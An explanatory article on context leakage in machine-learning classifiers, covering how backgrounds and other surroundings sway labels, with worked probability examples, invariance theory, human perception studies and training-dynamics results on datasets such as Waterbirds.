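# Context Leakage: When Irrelevant Surroundings Change How a Model Classifies an Object

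## What context leakage is and how it was noticed

Context leakage is a fault in which irrelevant surroundings change how a machine-learning model classifies an object. The usual example is a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, "cow" was not among the five labels with the highest confidence, which were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

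Both pictures show a cow, so "cow" is the right answer for each. The service gave that answer only for the cow on grass, which suggests that the answer depended partly on the grass. But the photographs also differ in pose and light, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the background. A counterfactual test isolates a feature's effect by comparing a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in that feature. Here, the inputs would be images of the same cow, cut out and pasted onto each background.

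The object is whatever the model has to judge. The context is everything else in the input, such as the background and neighbouring objects. The terms also apply to models that work with text, where the object is the question or decision and the context is the surrounding text or screen content.

### Training, features and shortcuts

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. It learns to do this from examples rather than from written rules. Developers collect pictures, people label each one, and a training procedure runs the pictures through a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. For each picture, the procedure computes a loss, most commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For a picture of a cow, this loss is about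 0.69 if the network gave "cow" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 if it gave 0.99. The procedure then shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the right label, not on which pixels produced that probability. If most cow pictures show grass, the network can lower its loss by responding to horns and hide, to the color green, or to some mixture of these.

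A cow's horns and hide are core features, which are properties of the object that determine its correct label. Grass is a spurious feature because it often appears with the label in the training pictures but does not determine it. This statistical link is called a spurious correlation, and it can vanish or reverse in new data, such as photographs of cattle by the sea. Statisticians say the distribution has changed when a model is used on pictures from a different mix of scenes than the ones it was trained on. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts the mistakes of classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It counts an error as spurious when the model's label is for something that often accompanies the contents of the picture but is absent from it. In one case, a model labelled a picture of a ski mask and the Alps "ski", though no skis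 were visible. For the best models, such errors made up as much as 15% of the mistakes on man-made objects.

Before using a model, developers split the collection of pictures at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. This test catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that identifies cows by the grass around them, because a random split puts cows on grass into both parts. If the test pictures include no beaches, a network that relies on grass can score as well as one that recognises the cow itself.

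Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made this the centre of a general account. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that set: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. New pictures with the same arrangement cannot separate the rules, and the network did very well on them. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to guessing. It had learned position. (A convolutional network, the type long standard in image work, applies the same small filters all over the picture, and its design would have blocked this particular escape.)

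Geirhos and colleagues used such cases to build a nested classification of decision rules. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Some of those fail on new data of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Others work on such data but fail when the data differ systematically from the training set and the spurious correlation they rely on breaks. These are shortcuts. The intended rule works on both kinds of data. The account also applies beyond images and machines. In one anecdote from the paper, rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint.

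Context leakage is the part of this family in which the misleading feature lies outside the object. Context can make a model miss an object that is there, like the cow on the beach, or report one that isn't. Geirhos and colleagues also mention that a network might label a green, hilly landscape with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep". *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP labeled pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in them had nothing to do with trains.

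Models vary greatly in how much they depend on an object's surroundings. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a diffusion classifier, which turns an image generator into a classifier by choosing the label that lets it reconstruct the picture best. Changing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by about 2. With the background removed entirely, OpenCLIP scored 97%, close to its original accuracy, while the diffusion classifier scored 81%, below its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

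People disagree about what counts as "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) separates several complaints that the word can cover: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the rule does not generalise, a human would not have judged that way, or the resulting errors could do harm. These mostly coincide in the cow example, but in other cases only some of them apply. For instance, a feature may generalise perfectly well even though no human would use it.

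### Neighbouring faults and an unsettled name

The closest relative of context leakage is texture bias, the claim that networks recognise objects more by surface pattern than by outline. The evidence came from artificial images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. For example, a standard network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also describe this as a shortcut, but texture is one of the object's own properties, whereas context leakage involves things outside the object.

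The evidence for texture bias has also weakened. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They also noticed that cat-and-elephant images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the classic test of texture bias had some context mixed into it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the test's score, which divides the number of correct shape answers by the total of correct shape and texture answers. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore earns the same score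 as one that gets 80% and 20%.

Adversarial noise is easier to distinguish from context leakage. An adversarial example is a picture with tiny alterations, usually invisible to a person, that someone has computed to make a model fail. The alterations can fall anywhere in the picture, including on the object being classified. In context leakage, the misleading surroundings, such as a beach behind a cow, are plainly visible, and nobody put them there to deceive the model. Both problems may still result from shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial alterations work partly by disturbing faint patterns that are highly predictive in the training data.

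Of the related terms, data leakage sounds the most like context leakage but differs from it the most. Data leakage occurs when training includes information that won't be available in use, such as a monthly salary column in a table for predicting yearly salary. A similar fault arises when X-rays of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, so that a network can score well by remembering patients. Both data leakage and context leakage inflate test results. In context leakage, however, the grass around a cow is present in the picture in both training and use, and only its link with the label fails. Splitting the data carefully fixes the problem of repeated patients but doesn't help with the cow, because even the most careful random split leaves cows on grass in both sets.

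"Context leakage" is not a settled term. Researchers who study this fault more often call it contextual bias, background bias, spurious correlations or shortcut learning, and some use "context leakage" for other things. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, use it for a transcription error. They highlighted one word on a page, sometimes after scrambling its letters, and asked a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together) to read it out. In about 4% of the scrambled cases the answer was simply wrong, and most of these wrong answers were other prominent words from the same page. This usage is related, since the surroundings affect the model's answer, but it covers only one kind of reading error. In computer security, *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "information leakage across contexts",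 for a breach of confidentiality in which an AI agent tells one customer another's account balance, which does not involve misjudging an object.

### From aid to liability

Computer vision researchers long wanted their programs to use more context. People recognise objects faster in the places where they expect them, and most objects in real scenes do appear in those places. Torralba (2003), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, developed a working method based on this. The program measures simple visual features across the whole scene and uses their correlation with the objects that such scenes contain. It can then estimate which objects are likely, where in the picture to look for them and at what size, all before searching for the objects themselves. In a street scene, for example, it would estimate that cars are likely and would not search for them in the sky.

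This method relies on the same kind of correlation that fails in the beach example. Torralba's program used it explicitly, as one source of evidence with a defined role. A network trained to predict labels from pixels learns such correlations without being designed to, and nothing in the result identifies the scene's contribution.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) traces doubts about image classification to the finding that a classifier could tell which dataset a picture came from, and that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others. Researchers then began to train classifiers on pieces of pictures that contain no recognisable object. If such a classifier beats chance, the background must carry information about the label. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) lists positive results for ordinary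 photographs, biomedical images, astronomical images and cancer pathology. In farm imagery, classifiers trained on background patches beat chance on six of eight datasets. These experiments show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a network that sees the whole picture uses it.

Around 2018, context began to look like a problem for image classifiers, and the usual example was a cow on a beach. A medical study from the same year had higher stakes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network that could identify where an X-ray was taken could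 predict the diagnosis fairly well without using any signs in the lungs. A separate network that the team trained to identify the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two.

The team scored its models by the chance that they ranked a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources mixed together. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at any images, scored 0.861. When the network was tested on one source at a time, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, its score dropped to 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. It scored 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana, though that figure is rough because there were only 39 positive cases.

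To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on mixed images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. A developer who saw only the internal score would have thought the worse training set was better. The team could not fully determine what else differed between the hospitals' images.

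A scanner can leak context just as a hospital can. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, using a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. Their devices were all the same model, but each left its own pattern of noise in the images, and a network could still identify the device perfectly after the team had corrected the visible artefacts. They then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, while varying how strongly illness was correlated with one device in the training data. With no correlation, the networks did about equally well on both devices. As the correlation increased, the results for the two devices diverged, and when it was at its maximum, the networks classified every patient scanned on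 one device as ill and every patient scanned on the other as healthy.

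## When the surroundings are evidence and when they mislead

In the training data, the grass around a cow and the hospital where an X-ray was taken both gave real information about the correct label, and a model should normally use such information. Probability theory specifies how much the background should change a judgment.

Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, and the two are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The animal's shape is nine times as common among cows as among camels, which favours cow 9 to 1. The animal is standing on sand, which appears behind 95% of the camels and 5% of the cows in the training photographs, and this favours camel 19 to 1. If shape and background vary independently within each species, the ratios multiply, and the odds of cow to camel become 9/1 × 1/19 = 9/19. The probability of cow is therefore 9/28, or about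 32%, so the model answers "camel".

For new photographs from the same mix of scenes, 32% is correct. Out of every 28 animals with this shape on sand, 9 are cows, so a model that ignored the sand and gave "cow" 90% would be far too confident. But on a coast where sand is as common behind cows as behind camels, the likelihood ratio for sand is 1 to 1, and the correct figure is 90%. Multiplying by the background's likelihood ratio is still the right method, but the model uses the old ratio, which training fixed in its weights, and so still gives 32%.

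Networks usually do this by adding. Taking the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, turns the product into a sum. Shape contributes +2.20 and sand −2.94, for a total of about −0.75, which again corresponds to 32%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) studies such sums for stable features, which predict the label equally well everywhere, and unstable features, whose link with the label changes from place to place. The sum is valid only if the features are independent within each class. For example, if photographers stand farther away on sand, the animals there look less distinct, and the ratio for shape depends on the background.

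Ignoring an unstable feature is safe, but it isn't always best. The same paper uses a standard test set of coloured handwritten digits, in which the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every version of the data. Colour predicts the label better than that in training, but its link with the label changes in new data. A classifier that uses only shape stays at 75% accuracy even in versions where colour, interpreted correctly, would do better. Similarly, on a coast where sand lies behind cows four times as often as behind camels, seeing sand raises the odds that the animal is a cow to 36 to 1, or 97%, and a model that ignores the sand gives too low a probability.

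### Defining what it means to ignore the background

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a part of the input not to matter to a model. Z is the irrelevant variable, here the type of ground. X(grass) is the picture the camera would have taken if the animal had stood on grass, with everything else unchanged, and X(sand) is the same for sand. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′ and for practically every picture, so an invariant model would give this cow the same probability on either ground. The definition covers every possible pair of pictures, whereas a counterfactual test checks only the pairs that someone has managed to make.

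Most of those pairs don't exist, because nobody can photograph the same cow at the same moment in a meadow and on a beach. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data, and found that the consequence depends on what causes what.

In many tasks the label causes the input. In a graph of such a task, arrows run from an animal's species and from the type of ground to the picture, since both affect what the camera records. A dashed line without an arrowhead joins species and ground to show a link that isn't causal. The link may exist because farmers keep cows on grass, or because whoever built the collection kept mainly the pictures of cows on grass. In this graph, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the ground among pictures with the same true label. It has to answer "cow" as often for cows on sand as for cows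 on grass, and the same must hold for camels.

In other tasks the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Readers vote after reading, so the arrow runs from the text to the votes. Z is the reviewer's tone, with an arrow to the text, and again a dashed line joins Z and the label. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, for instance, and book buyers quicker to click "helpful". With a shared cause of this kind, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of tone across all the reviews together, without sorting them by label first. (If the link comes from the way someone selected the reviews, and tone has no real bearing on helpfulness, the comparison within each label applies here too.)

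Enforcing the wrong condition harms a classifier. Suppose every picture without sand in the camel example shows grass. A perfect classifier then answers "cow" for 95% of the grass pictures and 5% of the sand pictures. Its answers vary with the ground because the species do, so a developer who required answers to be independent of the ground across all pictures would rule it out. Veitch and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained language models to predict a product's category tag from Amazon clothing reviews. They used training data that linked the tag with the reviewer's opinion, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text to test the models. The category affects the text, so the right condition is independence within each label. Penalizing dependence on opinion within each label made predictions steadier under the swaps, while penalizing it across all reviews made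 them less steady.

It isn't always clear which graph applies. As Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a writer may have had the label in mind while writing, or an annotator may have chosen it only after reading the text. Photographs are ambiguous in the same way. The animal's species affected its appearance before anyone took the picture, but the dataset label comes from a person who looked at the picture and may have used the scene too.

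### Why independence is not enough

Veitch and colleagues noted that an invariant model must meet the independence condition but that a model can meet it without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed how much weaker the condition is than invariance. They used the smallest possible case, in which Z and the model's answer each have two values. For any single picture, the answer can then respond to Z in only four ways: it is always "no", is always "yes", follows Z, or does the opposite of Z. Ordinary data show how often each answer occurs for each value of Z, but different mixtures of the four responses can produce the same counts.

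Suppose a classifier recognises half of the cows on grass and half of the cows on sand, so that among cows its answers are independent of the ground. If half the cows on each ground are brown and the rest are black, two very different classifiers could produce these counts. One recognises every brown cow and no black cows, so changing the ground never changes its answer. The other recognises brown cows only on grass and black cows only on sand, so moving any cow to the other ground reverses its answer. Fawkes and Evans proved that for any model with two possible answers, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the surroundings, Z, flips the answer. A developer can therefore reject a model that fails the independence condition, but passing it is not enough reason to approve the model.

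Veitch and colleagues also show that when all the variables are discrete, the only invariant functions in almost every causal model are those that use nothing Z affects. In a photograph, the ground can affect even the pixels that show the animal, because sand reflects light onto its belly. If the ground affects every part of a picture at least slightly, the only strictly invariant classifier gives every picture the same answer. This is a good reason to treat invariance as a matter of degree, as they did in their experiments by measuring how often the predicted label changed and how far the probabilities moved.

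### Deciding what counts as irrelevant

Someone still has to choose Z, and correlations in the data aren't enough to make that choice. Eisenstein imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. In his reverse example, half of all sentences contain a negation, so "delicious" can appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. The word then predicts nothing on its own, yet changing it still reverses the meaning of the sentence. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject matter.

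Suppose a wildlife survey photographs two species of bird that look the same, one of which lives on the coast and the other in mountain forest. The bird's appearance leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the scene favours one species 19 to 1, a model that uses the scene is right 95% of the time, while a model that is invariant to it can only guess. Veitch and colleagues accept that invariance can discard useful information in this way. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, but a model that is invariant to enthusiasm must disregard the extra detail as well, even if it is useful in every setting.

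Habitat doesn't determine a bird's species, so it is a spurious feature in the usual sense, but it is good evidence in a survey of wild birds. The standard in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* handles this better than invariance does. Under that standard, habitat is stable if the probability of each species, given the habitat, is the same everywhere the model will be used. That may be true across the survey's sites but not in a zoo. Whether using habitat is context leakage therefore depends on where people use the model, and you can't tell from the model alone.

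Sometimes the setting is part of what the model has to judge. If the task is to decide whether a car is illegally parked, moving a legally parked car in front of a fire hydrant changes the right answer, so the model's output should change too. A change in output caused by the weather or the colour of the buildings can still count as context leakage. Veitch and colleagues similarly say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion depends on the application.

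Context should matter most when the object is hard to see, and a rule against using it is hardest to defend when nobody could identify the object otherwise. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) shows a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob by itself but is easy to recognise in a picture of an office. Combining the evidence from the object and the scene as odds gives context this larger role without any special rule. If the animal's shape favoured cow 999 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the misleading sand would lower the probability of cow only to about 98%. If the shape were too blurred to favour either species, the classification would depend on the sand alone.

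### What people do

Human vision follows this pattern, including when context misleads. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students 247 slides of drawn scenes. On each trial a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second spot. A dot then marked one place in the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been there. In many slides the object broke at least one of five expectations: it floated in the air, let the background show through it, was the wrong size, sat somewhere odd (a hydrant on top of a mailbox), or didn't belong in the scene (a hydrant in a kitchen).

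Students missed 45.0% of the objects that broke an expectation and 24.9% of those that broke none. They also made slightly more false alarms for the odd objects, so a greater readiness to say "no" doesn't explain the misses. Biederman and colleagues combined both kinds of error into d′, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 for pure guessing. It fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 0.54 for objects that broke three expectations. An object in the wrong kind of scene, the closest match to the cow on the beach, was one of the milder problems. After adjustments for size, distance from the centre and camouflage, its d′ was 1.42, against 1.70 for normal objects. A wrong size lowered d′ to 0.61. An odd object didn't make normal objects in the same scene harder to recognise.

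Students in the experiment were less likely to report a truck that wasn't in a kitchen than a frying pan that wasn't there, which suggests that they sometimes answered from the scene alone. Hollingworth (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, repeated the experiment and again found an advantage for objects that fitted the scene. The advantage disappeared in versions that controlled for this kind of guessing, and in one version the objects that did not fit had the advantage. The scene may change what people guess more than how well they see. This distinction matters less for a comparison with classifiers, because the answer depends on the scene either way.

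In later experiments, people named the object themselves. For *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) marked a location on the screen, showed online participants a photograph for 200 milliseconds and had them type one word for the object there. When only the object was visible, participants named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest, as one would expect if people rely on the scene when the object gives them little information. Even a 25-millisecond view of the scene, followed by the object alone, improved accuracy. Moderately blurring the scene made no difference, but replacing it with a texture that had similar low-level statistics removed the benefit, so people were using what the scene depicted.

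In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator for tighter control over how objects broke expectations. They created 15,773 images of household rooms with 36 kinds of object. In some images, they lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air. In others, they enlarged it up to four times or moved it somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave to a bathroom. They recruited 400 people per experiment and again showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Every kind of change lowered people's accuracy. When a small object was both floating and in an unlikely place, people did much worse than when the same kind of object appeared on plain grey or random noise.

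Bomatter and colleagues also compared people with networks on the photographs from the earlier naming study, some of which showed objects cut out and pasted into other pictures. CATNet, built by Zhang and colleagues, and the newer CRTNet process the object and the scene separately before combining them. DenseNet, a standard network, received little more than the object. The table shows the percentage of objects that each identified correctly.

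| | Original scene | Object alone | Pasted into a matching scene | Pasted into a mismatched scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, smallest objects | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| CRTNet, smallest objects | 50.2 | 17.4 | 43.9 | 10.6 |
| CATNet, smallest objects | 37.5 | 6.1 | 29.2 | 3.6 |
| DenseNet, smallest objects | 13.1 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| People, largest objects | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
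| CRTNet, largest objects | 92.9 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 66.4 |
| CATNet, largest objects | 81.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 |
| DenseNet, largest objects | 74.9 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

Pasting itself can lower accuracy, because it creates unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes. With large objects, people did worse on a matching pasted scene than on the object alone. The fairest way to measure the effect of a misleading scene is therefore to compare the two pasted columns. For the largest objects, the difference is 11.7 percentage points for people, 21.3 for CRTNet, 31.3 for CATNet and 3.7 for DenseNet. People depended on the scene less than CRTNet and CATNet, which were designed to use it, and more than DenseNet, which was given very little of it. Having so little of the scene hurt DenseNet on the smallest objects, where it identified 13.1% in their original scenes, compared with 56.0% for people. The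 comparison between people and networks is rough, since people saw each image for a fifth of a second and could type any word, while the networks chose from 55 labels.

### Testing two abilities

A model that ignores context altogether can do well on a test that only puts objects on odd backgrounds, but it would fail on the blurred keyboard. Ying and colleagues proposed testing two abilities separately. Their test of background invariance places each clear object on a randomly chosen background. Their test of object disambiguation keeps each object on its usual background but makes the object hard to recognise with blur, fog, noise or another corruption.

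Ying and colleagues built both tests for two artificial datasets, one with plain coloured backgrounds and the other with photographed scenes. Each dataset shows ten kinds of object, such as boats and zebras, pasted onto backgrounds that usually go with the object's class in training. They then trained 170 models on each dataset, using different methods and random starting points. Models that did better on one test generally did worse on the other. The correlation between the scores was −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the scenes, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off.

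On the coloured backgrounds, ordinary training produced 29.1% accuracy on the background invariance test, which uses random backgrounds, and 95.2% on the object disambiguation test, where the background always matches the object's class. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group of examples with the highest loss, raised invariance accuracy to 40.9% but lowered disambiguation accuracy to 90.6%. A developer who ran only the invariance test would have missed that drop. It is just as easy to be misled by the disambiguation test alone, because a model could score 100% by distinguishing the ten background colours without using the object at all.

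The strength of the trade-off partly reflects the choice of models. For each dataset, 110 of the 170 models came from the team's own training method, which has an adjustable balance between pictures with random backgrounds and pictures with no object. The team trained models across the whole range of that balance, which would spread them along a trade-off. There were also exceptions on the scene photographs. GroupDRO did slightly worse than ordinary training on both invariance (34.2% against 35.4%) and disambiguation (68.2% against 71.9%). At one setting of the balance, the team's own method did slightly better than ordinary training on both (36.8% and 73.9%). So a model can get a few points better at using helpful backgrounds without getting worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

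Neither test includes a barely recognisable object on the wrong background. People faced something close to this in the pasted photographs, where they named only 5.9% of the smallest objects. If the object gives no usable evidence and the scene suggests the wrong object, no weighting of the two will produce the right answer. The best a model can do is report low confidence, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

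## Why training makes classifiers depend on backgrounds

Training rewards any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not it belongs to the object. In the cow and camel example, suppose there are two kinds of shape, and each animal has the one typical of its species 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only shape is right on 90% of the pictures, with an average loss of about 0.33. If it also uses the ground, which is typical of the species 95% of the time, its accuracy rises to 95% and its average loss falls to about 0.12, the lowest possible with these two features.

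But this classifier labels every cow on sand "camel", while one that used only shape would get 90% of those cows right. Training still worked correctly, since it produced the best classifier by the standard it was given. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, in which using a spurious feature can lower the error on new data of the same kind as the training data.

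### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides such failures because cows on sand are rare, so researchers also measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and context. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, now a standard dataset for this test. Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs, labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", and pasted onto a background of water or land. The background matches the bird in most of the 4,795 training pictures. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 pictures.

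Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of groups, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

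The same paper reports similar gaps for spurious features other than backgrounds. A network that judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair was correlated with being female, was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate on its worst group. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" usually accompanied a contradiction, was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on its worst group.

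### What the first steps of training learn

The bird alone determines the label in Waterbirds, so a network that recognised every bird would not need the background. A model with only two weights shows why training makes a classifier rely on the background anyway. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses this model to check a more general theory.

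Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the background a be +1 for water and −1 for land. The label and background agree with probability α. The model receives two numbers instead of a picture, β_c·y from the bird and β_s·a from the background, where β_c and β_s are the sizes of the two signals. The model multiplies these numbers by the weights w_c and w_s, respectively, and adds the results. It predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. The margin is the total multiplied by y, which is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

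Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and every example pulls on the weights equally hard. The bird's signal always matches the label, so every example pulls w_c upwards, and the average pull is β_c/2. For w_s, a fraction α of the examples pull upwards and the remaining 1 − α pull downwards, so the average pull is β_s(2α − 1)/2.

Now take β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, which is also the figure for Waterbirds, where Fazla and Hashemi count 4,555 matched training pictures and 240 exceptions. One training step of size η gives

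- w_c = 0.5η and w_s = 0.9η,
- a margin of 0.5η + 2 × 0.9η = 2.3η for a typical example,
- a margin of 0.5η − 2 × 0.9η = −1.3η for an exception.

After one training step, the model misclassifies every exception, even though the bird's signal points to the right label in all of them. The background got the larger weight, despite being less reliable, because its signal was twice as large.

For other values, the exceptions' margin after the first step is negative when β_s²(2α − 1) > β_c². The sizes are squared because each one affects both the weight and the input that the weight multiplies. Fazla and Hashemi give the condition as β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, but in their theorem the symbols stand for how strongly each feature drives learning, which in this model is the square of its size. They use the unsquared sizes in their toy experiment, though the difference is small at α = 0.95, where the background's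 signal has to be 1.05 times as large as the bird's under the squared condition and 1.11 times under the unsquared one. In either form, the left side is zero when α is 0.5, so a background that doesn't predict the label gets no weight at first, however conspicuous it is.

Their theorem covers very wide networks, under an approximation in which the output changes linearly with the weights. It also assumes that separate parts of the network process the bird and the background. If the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training, the network's expected margin is positive on typical examples and negative on exceptions. The corresponding loss is below 0.69, the loss of a coin-flip guess, on typical examples and above it on exceptions, so training initially makes the network worse than guessing on the exceptions. In a version where the strengths vary from picture to picture, the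 network can avoid this on an exception with a distinctive enough bird or a faint enough background.

Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. During training, they showed it landbirds on land, the same birds without the backgrounds, and the same backgrounds without the birds. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple features before complex ones simplicity bias.

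The two-weight model recovers if training continues. The pull of an example on the weights is 1/(1 + e^margin), so it weakens as the model gets the example more clearly right. With η = 1, the exceptions' margin is at its lowest, −1.36, after the second step. A typical example's pull is then about 0.07 and an exception's is about 0.80, but w_s still grows because there are 19 typical examples for every exception. After the sixth step, each exception pulls slightly more than 19 times as hard as a typical example, and w_s begins to shrink. w_c grows at every step because typical examples and exceptions both pull it upwards. After 22 steps the model classifies everything correctly.

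The background keeps some influence even then. Its contribution to the total levels off at about 1.47, half the logarithm of 19, while the bird's contribution grows without limit. This recovery depends on the bird's signal having no noise. A rule based on the bird alone then gets every example right, so the loss can fall to zero, but only if the bird outweighs the background.

### Why the exceptions may not correct the rule

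A developer may stop training before the model recovers. After ten steps, the two-weight model is right on 95% of examples and wrong on every exception. Sagawa and colleagues got a similar result when they stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, with an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. When they used a strong penalty on large weights, which also keeps a network from fitting all its training pictures, the accuracies were 95.7% and 21.3%. A developer who checked only average accuracy would not notice the problem in either network.

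Noise in an object's features also leads classifiers to use the background. Birds in real photos may be small, blurred or half hidden, so the features a network extracts from them sometimes point to the wrong label. The background then provides information that the bird doesn't, and using it lowers the average loss no matter how long training lasts.

A large network can also fit the exceptions by memorising them one by one, without changing its rule. The fully trained ResNet-50 correctly classified all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, but what it had learned from them didn't carry over well to new pictures. Once a network has memorised an exception, the loss on that picture is close to zero, so the picture has almost no further effect on the weights.

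In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) asked why a network would memorise the exceptions when it could learn a rule that covers them. An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data, and it can fit that data in many ways. The researchers argue that training favours the ways that require memorising fewer examples.

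Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, and the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of them. Each example consists of 100 noisy "core" numbers that reflect the label and 100 much less noisy "spurious" numbers that reflect the spurious feature. Because of the noise, even the best rule based on the core numbers gets about 16% of examples wrong, so a model that used it would have to memorise about 480 examples. A model that uses the spurious numbers can identify the spurious feature almost perfectly, so it has to memorise only the 300 examples where that feature doesn't match the label. If the feature matched the label only half the time, there would be 1,500 such examples, and the core rule would require less memorisation.

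The results fit this account. The best small model, which couldn't memorise much, misclassified 28.5% of the worst group. Very large models misclassified about 55% of it, even though their average error was lower. When the team replaced the spurious numbers with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best on the worst group too. They did worse than small models on that group only when the spurious numbers were at least as informative about the spurious feature as the core numbers were about the label.

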